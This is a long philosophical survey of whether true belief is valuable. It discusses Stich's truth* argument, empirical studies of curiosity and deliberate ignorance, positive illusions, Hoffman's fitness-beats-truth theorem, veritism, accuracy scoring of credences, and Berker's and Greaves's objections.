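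Susanna Rinard thinks that what a person should believe depends on the same sort of considerations as what she should do. In her view, evidence matters because people are usually better off believing the truth. For example, evidence that a shop is closed usually gives someone a reason to believe that it is, because otherwise she may waste a trip. Evidence that her husband has pneumonia gives her a reason to believe that he has it, because she can then look after him better.

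In 2015 Rinard wrote that evidence is typically a practical reason. Maguire and Woods object that this wrongly treats evidence as something to weigh against practical considerations. If Jones tells someone painful news, the pain of believing it does not weaken his testimony, but hearing from Smith that Jones always lies does. Rinard later said that evidence provides a practical reason rather than being one, which removes most of the disagreement. But she still suspects that a separate epistemic "ought" is a philosopher's invention, and that someone who believes as they should has made no error. Maguire and Woods think such a person can still be criticized, like someone who rightly breaks a promise.

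### Stich's question about truth*

Stephen Stich asked in 1990 why anyone should care about truth rather than some similar property. Sosa compares truth with the goals of other activities, whereas Stich compares it with other ways of sorting beliefs. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs are states of the brain, and a brain state is true or false only under a mapping that assigns it a truth condition, which is the circumstance in which it counts as true.
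2. The mapping we ordinarily use is one of a great many possible mappings. Under another mapping, the same brain states would have different conditions, and we could call a state true* if its condition under that mapping obtained.
3. We favour the ordinary mapping only because it fits our intuitions about what our thoughts refer to, and we might easily have inherited different intuitions.
4. So a person who wants true beliefs for their own sake, and not true* ones, has no better ground for her preference than familiarity.

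A standard example from the philosophy of language shows how truth and truth* could differ. Many philosophers think that "water" refers to H₂O because that is what people were in contact with when they learned to use the word. Suppose an astronaut lands on a planet whose rivers contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst as water does. If she points at a glass of it and thinks "That is water", her belief is false. But her belief is true* on a mapping where "water" refers* to any liquid that behaves like water. Most of her beliefs about water back home would be both true and true*.

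Stich thought that people who understood this would be much less inclined to value truth for its own sake. As Grimm notes, Stich did think people value some things that way, including their health, their happiness and the welfare of their children.

One reply is that only truth explains why people succeed in what they do. Suppose a mapping swaps left and right, so that the state we call believing that the left fork leads to Larissa is true* only if the right fork leads there. A traveller in this state who wants to reach Larissa will turn left, so she will arrive if her belief is true and get lost if it is true*.

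But other mappings do better. When the thirsty astronaut drinks from the glass, her thirst goes away although her belief was false, and the fact that it was true* seems to explain why. One could even call a belief true* whenever acting on it would get the believer what she wants. True* beliefs would then always be useful, while true ones are useful only most of the time. However, saying that she succeeded because she had the sort of belief that leads to success explains nothing. And to work out which of her beliefs were true* in this sense, she would want the truth about what would happen if she acted on them.

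So the reply shows that truth is more useful than many of its rivals, and that people would need some truths even to choose a rival. But Stich was mainly attacking the idea that truth is valuable for its own sake, and the reply does not defend that idea.

Perrine also objects that Stich does not distinguish carefully enough between truth and reference. The mapping determines what the astronaut's thought is about. Once that is settled, whether the thought is true depends only on the world. On the alternative mapping, she believes that the glass contains a water-like liquid, and this is true. It may be arbitrary that our thoughts are about some things rather than others, but it doesn't follow that wanting them to be right about those things is arbitrary. Stich could still ask why we should want our brain states to stand in this relation to the world, but this question is less damaging, since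 a person can value getting things right without preferring one mapping to another.

### Standards that nobody can leave

Critics of Sosa and Hazlett often object that people can leave a club or ignore coffee but can't stop being assessed as believers. If someone says she no longer cares about evidence, others can still criticise her for believing things her evidence does not support.

Grimm makes the objection more precise with an example. A man weighs the evidence soberly and concludes that God does not exist, which makes him miserable. We could call his belief "comfort-unjustified", and he could agree without seeing any need to change his mind. But if he had reached the same conclusion by guessing, and agreed that his belief was unjustified as a way of getting at the truth, he would seem to be accepting that he should give it up. Both criticisms assess the belief relative to a goal, so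 Sosa has to explain why only one of them seems binding.

Defenders of the view can answer, as Flowerree did with the example of Sam's paranoia, that something can be inescapable without having authority. Perrine rejects the view but makes the same point about Sisyphus, who would have no reason to push his boulder up the hill even if Zeus had made him unable to stop wanting to.

This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can opt out, but Grimm also claims that people who accept an epistemic criticism thereby recognise a reason to act on it. This is plausible in the religious case, but the man there also has practical reasons to be right about God, since his answer may affect how he lives. Grimm makes the same claim about someone who forms a belief about blades of grass incompetently, and thinks that he should try to improve his position if he can. That seems too demanding, since a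 man who learns that his count was careless surely doesn't have to count again. Perhaps he should be less confident of the number, but it is unclear whether this "should" is any more binding than the rules of chess.

### Why anyone should care

Perrine's own objection is that if epistemic value is only value according to a certain standard, someone who is completely indifferent to it is making no mistake, and he thinks she is. Pointing out that true beliefs keep people alive does not answer the objection, because that would be just as good a reason to care about having true beliefs if there were no such thing as epistemic value. Maguire and Woods can accept all of this, since they think people should care about correct beliefs only when there are practical reasons to have them. So Perrine's objection will mainly persuade people who already share his intuition about the indifferent person.

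Perrine also argues, drawing on Stich, that the view makes disputes about epistemic value unimportant. Suppose Sosa is right that, by epistemic standards, true belief and belief that is true because of the believer's competence are both fundamentally valuable. We could invent epistemic* standards, by which only true belief is valuable, and epistemic** standards, by which only justified belief is. If none of these standards has any authority, why should philosophers argue about the first set and ignore the others? Pritchard might answer that epistemic standards match the goal of inquiry, but Perrine replies that we could also invent inquiry*, whose goal matches the epistemic* standards. A defender could say that the ordinary standards are familiar and useful, but Perrine points out that this may not be true for every community, and that bolder people might want to try other standards.

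This is not a serious problem for everyone, because people can argue sensibly about chess openings without thinking that chess matters more than draughts. It is more awkward for philosophers such as Pritchard, who are not satisfied with saying that knowledge is better than true belief only because it is more useful. They can hardly say that our reasons for using epistemic standards at all are purely practical.

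Nolfi (2026), in *Explaining the Normative Significance of Epistemic Evaluation*, notes that people ordinarily take epistemic evaluation to bear on what they ought to believe, all things considered. She argues that a theory should explain this bearing, not merely allow for it, and that familiar versions of two popular kinds of explanation do not fully vindicate it. Philosophers who think epistemic reasons have real authority must also explain that authority, and Callahan (2023), in *Why are Epistemic Reasons Normative?*, asks what its source could be.

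Maguire and Woods can explain most cases, because people nearly always have some practical reason to be right, and even a weak reason is enough when nothing counts against it. The passer-by at the memorial is an exception if she has no practical reason at all. Maguire and Woods can say, as Willoughby does about the idealised Max, that we are overusing a good rule of thumb. But that would explain why the passer-by seems to have a reason without showing that she has one, so it would not give Nolfi what she asks for.

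## What people want from belief, and what true belief gives them

Psychologists and biologists have studied two partly empirical questions: how often people have a practical reason to be right, and whether, as Aristotle claimed, they want to know things they have no use for. The results bear directly on whether true beliefs are useful and on terminal value, meaning what agents in fact want for its own sake. They bear on final value only with a further premise. For example, some philosophers in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey think that all value consists in satisfying people's desires, so they could argue that true belief is valuable for its own sake if people want it for its own sake. Ross could not use the evidence in that way, and he would not have to change his mind if nobody cared about truth.

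### Information that nobody can use

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) let two macaque monkeys choose between two coloured targets on a screen. One colour produced a symbol that indicated whether a big or a small drink of water was coming, and the other produced a meaningless symbol. The drink came a few seconds after the choice, and the two sizes were equally likely whichever colour the monkey chose. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other chose it nearly always.

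The monkeys might have used the news to prepare for the water, for instance by tensing their cheeks to enjoy it more. To test this, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka ran a second version in which an informative symbol always appeared well before the drink, so the monkeys chose only between getting the news at once and getting it a little later. They still preferred it at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices. Recordings from 47 neurons, which the experimenters took to be dopamine neurons, suggested that the cells that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of information.

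Trivia questions are closer to what most people mean by curiosity. Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009), put 40 of them to 19 students in a brain scanner. The students guessed each answer silently, then rated how curious they were and how confident they were of the guess. If *P* is a student's confidence, from 0 to 1, the curve that best fitted the ratings was

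curiosity = −0.49 − 0.39*P* + 4.77*P*(1 − *P*),

where curiosity is measured in standard deviations from that student's own average. The curve peaks when *P* is about 0.46, so students were most curious when they thought they had roughly an even chance of being right. More curiosity also went with more activity in part of the caudate, a brain region that earlier studies had linked to the anticipation of rewards.

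People can rate their curiosity without giving anything up, so Kang and colleagues also tested whether they would make a sacrifice for an answer. Ten students had to spend tokens from a limited supply to see an answer, and another 20 had to wait for it. Students in both groups chose to do so more often when they were more curious.

In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk electric shocks to satisfy their curiosity or hunger. The 32 participants, who had arrived hungry, watched videos of magic tricks and then saw a wheel of fortune showing the odds of a gamble. If they gambled and won, they might learn the secret of the trick after the experiment, but if they lost, they could expect a shock, which the experimenters had demonstrated beforehand. In other rounds the prize was food. People gambled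 less as the risk of a shock rose, but more when they were more curious or found the food more appealing. A one-unit increase in their ratings of curiosity or the food's appeal roughly doubled the odds that they would gamble.

To test whether curious people simply underestimate risks, Lau and colleagues asked a new group of 29 people to estimate their chances before deciding whether to gamble. They found no sign that curiosity changed the estimates. They saw the same willingness to gamble in 61 people in a scanner, about half of whom faced trivia questions instead of magic tricks. In the scanner experiment, however, the appeal of food had a stronger effect than curiosity did.

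The answers had some slight use, since someone who knows how a trick works can show off to her friends. But few people would risk a shock for that, and it can't explain what the monkeys did. People and some animals therefore seem to want certain information for more than its practical use, though it is less clear that they want truth.

### Truth, certainty and good news

The monkeys may have wanted good news. If learning that a big drink is coming pleases them more than learning that a small one is coming disappoints them, early news is enjoyable on average, even though it never changes the drink. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention a possibility of this kind themselves, and *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops it into a mathematical model. The model also fits an experiment with a third target that gave informative symbols half the time. Monkeys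 preferred that target to one that never gave information, but liked it less than one that always did.

Studies of people give this explanation some support. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity* (Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues, 2019), participants' pay included prizes from two lotteries, and they could find out in advance about only one. They differed a good deal in whether they asked about the more uncertain prize or the more valuable one. In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, people who took a placebo sought more information about possible gains than about possible losses. (People who took L-DOPA, which enhances dopamine function, did not show this difference.) Someone who wanted truth for its own sake would have no reason to prefer truths about gains.

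But savouring cannot explain why people risked a shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, because the secret is not good news. Lau and colleagues compare curiosity with a craving, in which the prospect of an answer produces an urge that can be stronger than the value the person expects the answer to have. They prefer this to one traditional explanation, that curiosity is unpleasant, like an itch, and people seek answers to get rid of it. On that explanation, people want the answer only as a means to relief, and Lau and colleagues find little direct evidence for it.

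Craving an answer for its own sake is poor evidence that the answer is worth having. *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* describes how people choose to look at pictures of death and violence, and warns against concluding from their brain activity that they find the experience rewarding. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier evidence that people have a strong urge to find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently, although the answer may only make them regret their choice.

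People may instead want to stop being uncertain, and not mind whether the answer they settle on is true. The experiments do not rule this out, because every informative symbol and every answer was both accurate and enough to settle the question. The low curiosity of confident students in the trivia study does not rule it out either. A confident student thinks she already has the truth, even if she is wrong, so she would lose interest whether she wanted truth or certainty.

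One could separate the desire for truth from the desire to end uncertainty by asking people in advance whether they would accept a false answer that they would go on to believe. Suppose Lau and colleagues had offered participants a convincing but mistaken explanation of the trick, told them it was mistaken, and promised to make them forget this afterwards. Someone who wanted only to end her uncertainty would have as much reason to risk a shock for this explanation as for the real secret. Most people would probably turn it down. That would be better evidence of a desire for truth than any of these experiments provide, though it would still concern only questions that already interested them, and not ones like the surnames of Piller's passengers.

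### Choosing not to know

People also turn down truths that matter to them a great deal. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), call this deliberate ignorance, which they define as choosing not to know the answer to a question of personal interest even when the answer is free. They had interviewers visit 1,016 German adults at home, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, region and size of settlement, and then repeated the study with 1,002 adults in Spain. In Germany, the percentages who did not want to know were as follows:

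| Question | Did not want to know |
|---|---|
| What your partner will die of | 90.4% |
| When your partner will die | 89.5% |
| When you will die | 87.7% |
| What you will die of | 87.3% |
| Whether your new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% |
| The result of a recorded football match you are watching | 76.9% |
| What you are getting for Christmas | 59.6% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% |
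| Whether an expensive sapphire you bought is genuine | 48.6% |
| The sex of your unborn child | 40.3% |

The Spanish results were similar. Only about 1 per cent of participants wanted to know the answer to every question.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain these choices by anticipated regret. Suppose a 50-year-old woman expects that learning she will die early would lower her satisfaction with life by 50 units, and that learning she will live to be very old would raise it by 20. She may then regret finding out by as much as 50 units, but not finding out by at most 20. If she wants to minimize her greatest possible regret, she will choose not to know, however unlikely an early death is. The theory predicts that people who avoid risky gambles will also be more inclined to avoid knowledge. They were, but by only about four percentage points on average.

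The 1 per cent figure is easy to misread because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero picked events that seemed likely to make people prefer ignorance, and left out questions like next week's lottery numbers. The sapphire test would have cost 50 euros, so refusing it was not deliberate ignorance by their own definition. The football fan will know the result in an hour and is only choosing when to learn it. The questions about death are better evidence that people prefer ignorance, but they are hypothetical, and people may answer differently when the information really exists.

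In real decisions, though, people sometimes prefer not to know the truth. Ralph Hertwig and Dagmar Ellerbrock estimate that about 40 per cent of the adults they studied believed the Stasi, the East German secret police, had kept a file on them, and that more than half of these people never went to read it. Some told interviewers they were afraid of finding out which friends or relatives had informed on them. In a study from Malawi that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite, 20 per cent of adults at risk of HIV did not collect their test results even when offered money. One cancer patient in *Cause or Effect?*, a study of how patients live with an uncertain prognosis, said that not knowing her future let her "take it a day at a time".

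These choices raise a difficulty for Kornblith's claim that anyone with desires has reason to want true beliefs. He can cite the theorem that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a choice, and knowing the date of one's death would certainly help with saving for old age. But the theorem counts only the effects of evidence on what a person chooses, not the dread the person feels in the meantime. If that dread counts too, even free information can do more harm than good. *Uncertainty about paternity* uses this argument to defend the majority of men in both countries who preferred not to find out whether a child was theirs, against philosophers and statisticians who thought it irrational to leave cheap information unused.

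These findings are compatible with people wanting truth for its own sake, because a person may want something for its own sake and still give it up to avoid misery. Declining to know is also different from wanting to be wrong. Nobody asked the Germans whether they would like to believe falsely that their marriages would last. In James's terms, they gave up a chance to gain a truth, but they did not accept an error. The evidence does count against the idea that people always experience uncertainty as bad, since most would rather live with it than learn when they will die.

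### Hazlett's argument from flattering errors

Declining to find out when one will die is compatible with having no false beliefs at all. In *A Luxury of the Understanding* (2013), Allan Hazlett argues that false beliefs are sometimes better for people than true ones, and not only in odd cases like the jump over the ravine. He thinks this happens systematically on certain subjects, above all ourselves. His argument runs roughly like this:

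1. Most people think better of themselves, and of their prospects, than the facts warrant.
2. People who do this are generally better off for it than people who see themselves accurately.
3. So on this subject an accurate view is generally worse for the person who has it.

Hazlett also thinks that we are often better off thinking more highly of our friends than is accurate. If he is right, a defender of final value can still say that an accurate view of oneself has some value for its own sake. Someone like Lynch, who holds that believing the truth is part of a flourishing life, has a harder time responding, because the people with false beliefs seem to be the ones flourishing.

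The evidence for the first two steps comes largely from a line of research that Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown started with *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988). They reviewed studies suggesting that most people rate themselves too highly, overestimate how much control they have, and are too optimistic about the future. Many psychologists at the time thought that seeing oneself accurately was a mark of mental health, but Taylor and Brown argued that these "positive illusions" help people be happy, care about others and work productively.

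Critics doubted that the studies had identified illusions. Most people can't be kinder than the median person, but a woman who says she is kinder than most may well be right. If she is right and also happier than most, her happiness does not come from an error about her kindness. Later researchers often compared what people said about themselves with test scores or other people's opinions of them.

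*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner et al., 2019) pooled results from 299 samples with nearly 127,000 participants. People with inflated views of themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed, and studies that followed people over time suggested that the inflated view came first. Self-enhancers made a good impression on strangers but lost this advantage once people knew them well, and those who exaggerated their competence struck others as less warm.

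People who overrate themselves may be happier because they think highly of themselves, not because they are wrong. Researchers often measure self-enhancement as the difference between how able a person thinks she is and how able she is. Even if happiness depended only on how able she thinks she is, the difference would still tend to go with happiness, because people who think highly of themselves have larger differences on average. Sarah Humberg and colleagues tested this in *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* (2019), using data from five studies on how people rated their own reasoning and vocabulary. For most measures, a high opinion of oneself predicted good adjustment, whether or not it was accurate.

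On that account, a clever person who knows she is clever is about as well off as a dull person who thinks he is clever, so knowing the truth does her no harm. But the dull person can think highly of himself only by being wrong, and Hazlett's argument still applies to him. Hazlett's conclusion then becomes the less surprising one that people are better off without unflattering truths about themselves, at least when they don't need them to make decisions. That fits McGrath's mixed policy of being accurate about oncoming cars and generous about oneself.

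Researchers also disagree about how people stay optimistic. Tali Sharot and others have argued that when people learn how likely a misfortune is, they revise their own estimate more readily if it was too high than if it was too low. Burton and colleagues claimed to find the same pattern for neutral events, which would suggest that it is unrelated to optimism. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, report that they could not replicate this finding.

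### Depressive realism

If illusions make people happy, depressed people might see things more accurately. In 1979 Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to choose whether to press a button, and then to judge how much control they had over a green light. When the button made no difference but the light came on often, students who were not depressed tended to think they were controlling it, and depressed students were less likely to make this mistake. The idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser" became popular well beyond psychology.

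The theory of depressive realism has not held up well in later studies. Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies in *Depressive Realism* (2012) and found a very small effect. On average, depressed people were also too optimistic, but less so than others. Then Dev, Don Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, gave a version of the original task and a test of overconfidence to nearly 250 online workers and 134 students. They found no relation between symptoms of depression and accuracy on either. According to HealthDay (2022), Don Moore said that the results had undermined his own belief in the theory. Alloy replied that the new team had not repeated her experiment exactly, and that the differences in design might explain the different result.

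The failure weakens Hazlett's case less than it might seem to, because depressive realism is about who is more accurate and Hazlett needs a claim about who is better off. Depressed people could be just as wrong as everyone else, but in ways that don't help them. Hazlett does lose the suggestion that seeing the world as it is tends to make people miserable.

### False beliefs that evolution might favour

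Natural selection favors beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce. True beliefs about cliffs and predators can do this, but so can some false beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes hypothetical creatures that come to believe a predator is nearby whenever they hear a sudden noise. Most of these beliefs are false, yet the creatures do well as long as they are right when a predator is there.

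The arithmetic is the same as for James's two aims. If running away needlessly does a creature 1 unit of harm and failing to run from a predator does 99, the creature should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 100. It may then run dozens of times when there is no predator for each time it escapes a real one.

In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett point out that a creature that runs when there is probably no predator need not have any false beliefs. It could correctly believe that a predator is unlikely and run anyway because the risk is too great. Similarly, someone who leaves a building when the smoke alarm goes off needn't think there is a fire. So a tendency to act cautiously is not enough for what McKay and Dennett call adaptive misbelief. The false beliefs must have been useful systematically, not by luck, and useful in themselves, not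 just by-products of a useful system that sometimes goes wrong.

McKay and Dennett consider a range of candidates, including self-deception and religious belief, and conclude that only positive illusions pass. Their conclusion therefore depends on much the same evidence as Hazlett's, and Humberg's results matter to both. If what helped our ancestors was a high opinion of themselves, evolution would have favoured that opinion in competent and incompetent people alike, and only some of them would have been mistaken. It also takes a further step to get from happiness to reproductive success. (A contented ancestor may have had fewer children than an anxious one.)

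### Fitness beats truth

McKay and Dennett look for exceptions to the rule that evolution favours accuracy. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further and thinks that evolution almost never favours accurate perception. He compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the machine without resembling anything inside it.

He and his colleagues began with computer simulations in which creatures competed for resources. In many of these, the best amount of a resource was in the middle, as with salt, where too little and too much are both fatal. Creatures that could see only whether there was a little or a lot did worse than creatures that could see only whether the amount was good or bad for them. The second kind often drove the first to extinction, even though the second kind could not tell too little from too much.

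In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues prove a general theorem comparing two strategies a creature could use to choose between options based on what it perceives. With the "Truth" strategy, the creature works out which state of the world most probably lies behind each perception and picks the option whose most probable state has the higher payoff. With the "Fitness-only" strategy, it works out the average payoff that goes with each perception and picks the option with the higher average.

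Suppose a creature can go towards something green or something blue. Behind green there is a 40 per cent chance of nothing, a 30 per cent chance of a pond worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of a stream worth 10. Behind blue there is a 60 per cent chance of a puddle worth 4, and otherwise nothing. A creature using the Truth strategy assumes the most likely outcome for each colour, which is nothing for green and a puddle for blue, so it goes to blue and gets 2.4 on average. A creature using the Fitness-only strategy goes to green and gets an average of 6.

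Fitness-only never does worse on average, because it chooses whatever has the highest average payoff. According to the theorem, if a creature has *n* possible perceptions and the payoffs and prior probabilities are chosen at random, Fitness-only does strictly better with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1). This lower bound is 50 per cent when *n* is 5 and 98 per cent when *n* is 101.

The comparison is odd because a creature that knew the true probabilities behind green and blue, and what ponds and puddles were worth, would also go to green. The "truth" strategy loses because it throws away every possibility except the most likely one, which nobody who values true belief recommends. Hoffman's side can reply that the winning creature doesn't need to know about ponds, only that green is worth 6. That is a fair point, but the result then depends on each thing the creature sees having one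 fixed payoff.

Manolo Martínez argues in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) that the result holds only for creatures with very simple connections to the world. If a creature has to combine several kinds of information to work out what is useful, it does best to form a picture of the facts first. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Marlene Berke and colleagues simulated creatures with many independent goals but only one way of seeing, and found that accurate perception tended to win. A person, for example, may want a stick for kindling one day and as a weapon the next, but her eyes can't change with her goals.

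Hoffman's argument may also defeat itself, since it relies on evolutionary theory, which scientists support with observations of fossils and animals. He replies that his theorem is about perception and doesn't apply to mathematics or logic. That protects the proof, but it does less to support the claim that the proof describes how our eyes evolved, because this claim depends on what biologists have seen.

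Berke's result partly supports Kornblith and Willoughby, who also argue that accurate beliefs are useful to creatures with many changing aims. But the simulated creatures had to act on everything they saw. Selection of this kind does not favor accuracy in beliefs that hardly ever guide a choice, which for many people include most of what they believe about politics, the distant past and their own talents.

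## Whether the value of truth explains the rules of good belief

Most people's beliefs about the distant past never guide a choice, but someone who holds such beliefs on no evidence still seems to be making a mistake. The usefulness of true belief does not explain this well, but its final value might explain it better. If true belief is good for its own sake, following the evidence may be the best way to get it, whether or not the belief ever guides a choice.

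The rules of good belief don't follow from the claim that true belief is good alone. Pleasure may also be good for its own sake, but it doesn't follow that people ought always to do whatever produces the most pleasure. Deriving the rules from the value of true belief requires a further claim about how that value determines what a person ought to believe.

### Veritism

Alvin Goldman, the best-known veritist, made such a claim. Selim Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, quotes him as calling true belief "the ultimate value in the epistemic sphere" and as holding that beliefs are justified when they come from processes that tend to produce true ones. Goldman's theory is a form of reliabilism, which Berker sets out in simplified form:

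1. True beliefs have epistemic value for their own sake, false beliefs have disvalue, and nothing else has either.
2. One way of forming beliefs is better than another if it tends to produce a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones.
3. A way of forming beliefs is reliable if it does well enough by this measure, and a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it.

Ordinary eyesight in good light passes this test, and wishful thinking fails it. Berker calls theories like this teleological because they start from what is good and derive what people ought to believe from what promotes it. Utilitarians similarly derive what people ought to do from what promotes pleasure and prevents pain.

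Reliabilism's opponents often agree that justification is valuable because it leads to truth. Laurence BonJour argued that a belief is justified only if the believer has access to what makes it likely to be true, but he also wrote that justification would be "of dubious worth" if it did not lead to truth.

One clear advantage of veritism over instrumentalism is that it doesn't depend on everyone wanting the truth. A hedonist thinks a pleasure is good even if some people are indifferent to it. Likewise, a veritist can say that a true belief about Russell's left-handedness has epistemic value even if Kelly has no interest in the subject. Kelly's argument from indifference therefore does not count against veritism.

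### Scoring degrees of belief

Goldman's theory covers beliefs that a person either has or lacks, but people are more confident of some things than of others. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy-first epistemologists try to derive the rules for credences from the single aim of accuracy, so theirs is the most precise form of veritism.

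They need a way to measure accuracy, and many use the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. Give each claim the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The score is the sum of the squared distances between these values and the person's credences:

score = (*v*₁ − *c*₁)² + (*v*₂ − *c*₂)² + …

Here *v* is the value of a claim and *c* is the credence in it. A lower score is better, and a perfect score is 0.

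Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and a credence of 0.5 that it won't. These add up to 1.2, which breaks the laws of probability. If it rains, she scores (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. If it doesn't, she scores (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.74. Now compare her with someone whose credences are 0.6 and 0.4:

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it does not |
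|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second person is closer to the truth whatever the weather. Whenever someone's credences in a claim and its denial don't add up to 1, splitting the correction equally between them improves her score whether the claim is true or false. If the total is off by *d*, the score improves by *d*²/2, which here is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. Someone whose credences add up to 1 can't improve her score in one case without making it worse in the other.

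In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws and are more accurate however the world turns out. Later versions of the theorem add that if credences obey the laws, no others are certain to be more accurate. If it is irrational to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate, everyone's credences ought to obey the laws of probability. The argument does not depend on bets or on practical benefits such as money.

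The theorem depends on how one measures accuracy. If we add up the distances without squaring them, both people in the example score 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, so neither is more accurate. A standard version of the theorem assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores for the individual claims, that each score changes smoothly with the credence, and that the measure is "strictly proper". This last condition means that anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability expects those credences to be more accurate than any others.

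Plain distance fails this condition. A man who is 60 per cent confident of rain would expect to do better, by that measure, if he were certain of it. This seems a good reason to reject the measure, since he has no more evidence of rain than before. But the reason relies on the idea that a credence of 0.6 is sometimes the right one to have. A critic can therefore say that the theorem does not start from the value of truth alone, because a view about which credences are reasonable has already helped to choose the measure. (Some philosophers choose a measure by the decisions people base on their credences, but that brings practical benefits back in.)

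The theorem also implies little about evidence. Suppose the woman knows that the chance of rain is 70 per cent. Any credences that would score better than hers whether or not it rains put rain below 0.7, and those that also obey the laws of probability put it between about 0.59 and 0.61. But her credence in rain is already right, so she should keep it and lower her credence in no rain to 0.3, even though this will worsen her score if the day is dry. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have raised a similar worry about Joyce's argument.

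Accuracy-first epistemologists can reply that she should choose the credences with the best (lowest) expected score. If we weight the two outcomes by their chances, 0.7 and 0.3 have an expected score of 0.42, while 0.6 and 0.4 have one of 0.44. This gives the right answer, but only because the weights are the chances that her evidence supports. If a person uses his own credences as the weights, the credences he already has will always get the best expected score on a strictly proper measure. A paranoid man who is certain that the postal service is spying on him can pass this test if his other credences fit with that one.

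Expected accuracy does bear on how credences should change. In *Justifying conditionalization* (2006), Greaves and Wallace prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization has the best expected epistemic value of any rule for responding to new evidence. Conditionalization requires a person who learns something to adopt the credences she previously had on the supposition that it was true. This rules out many ways of ignoring evidence, but it doesn't help the paranoid man if he started out with the wrong suppositions.

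### The scientist and the grant

Even if veritists could fill these gaps, Berker thinks they would still face a problem much like the best-known problem for utilitarians. He illustrates it with a case that goes back to Roderick Firth.

Suppose a scientist has thought hard about whether God exists and concluded that he does not. She needs a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers, and she is such a bad liar that she will get it only if she really believes in God. With the grant, she would learn a great many important truths and correct many errors. Hardly anyone thinks that her belief in God would be justified if she could make herself hold it. But a veritist who judges beliefs by how well they promote truth seems to have to say that it would be.

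Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons. Someone may reasonably put up with a painful operation for her own later health, but hurting one person to benefit another is harder to justify. Berker says that veritists ignore "the separateness of propositions". Whether the scientist's belief in God is justified does not depend on what it would do for her beliefs about physics. He thinks this is clearer than the point about persons, since nearly everyone allows some sacrifices of one person's interests for another's.

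Holding that only significant truths have value does not help, because all the scientist's discoveries may be significant. *A solution, and a problem, for veritism* (2023) describes this view as a common reply to the objection about pointless truths. Replacing truth with another value, such as having beliefs that the evidence supports, does not help either, because the scientist could acquire one unsupported belief in order to gain a thousand supported ones.

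Foley's version of the goal handles this case better. It is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods *now*, so the scientist's later discoveries don't count. Berker finds it arbitrary to value only present true beliefs, and he adds that people who deliberate usually aim to have the right answer when they finish. He also looks for cases in which the benefits are immediate. In one, a man knows that exactly one of three equally plausible claims is false, gives up trying to work out which, and goes back to believing all three. He gains two true beliefs and one false one.

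This case is less persuasive than the scientist's. Each claim is two-thirds likely to be true. If an error is less than twice as bad as a truth is good, then by James's arithmetic, each claim is worth believing on its own. The man's beliefs may still be irrational, since he knows that they can't all be true, but he isn't sacrificing one of them for the sake of the others.

Berker's objection to reliabilists is stronger. Reliabilists don't count the scientist's discoveries either, because they judge a process only by the beliefs it produces directly. So Berker imagines someone who, whenever he wonders whether a number is prime, concludes that it isn't. Only about 8 per cent of the numbers up to a million are prime, and primes become rarer as the numbers get larger, so this process is very reliable. When it leads him to believe that 7 is not prime, his belief is plainly unjustified, even though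 the process is reliable.

A reliabilist can say that the relevant process is narrower, for example guessing about numbers below 10, and that this process isn't reliable. Berker answers that one can construct a similar case however narrowly the reliabilist describes the process. That seems right as long as the description covers many beliefs and doesn't mention how well the evidence supports them. If it does mention this, the reliabilist is using evidence to explain what reliability was supposed to explain.

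### Emily and the summerhouse

The blog post *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes* reproduces a version of the problem for accuracy-first epistemology that Hilary Greaves published in 2013. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. She knows that ten more children are in a summerhouse, that they can read her mind, and how her beliefs will affect whether they come out to play. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. As her credence that there is one rises to certainty, each child's probability of coming out falls steadily to one half.

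If she believes what she sees, the best credence she can have about each of the other ten is 0.5. Each of these credences carries a Brier penalty of 0.25 whether or not the child comes out, so her total penalty is 2.5. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, the penalty for that error is 1, but she can then be certain, and right, that the other ten will come out. Her total penalty is 1, so the denial leaves her more accurate overall. The same would be true with only five children in the summerhouse.

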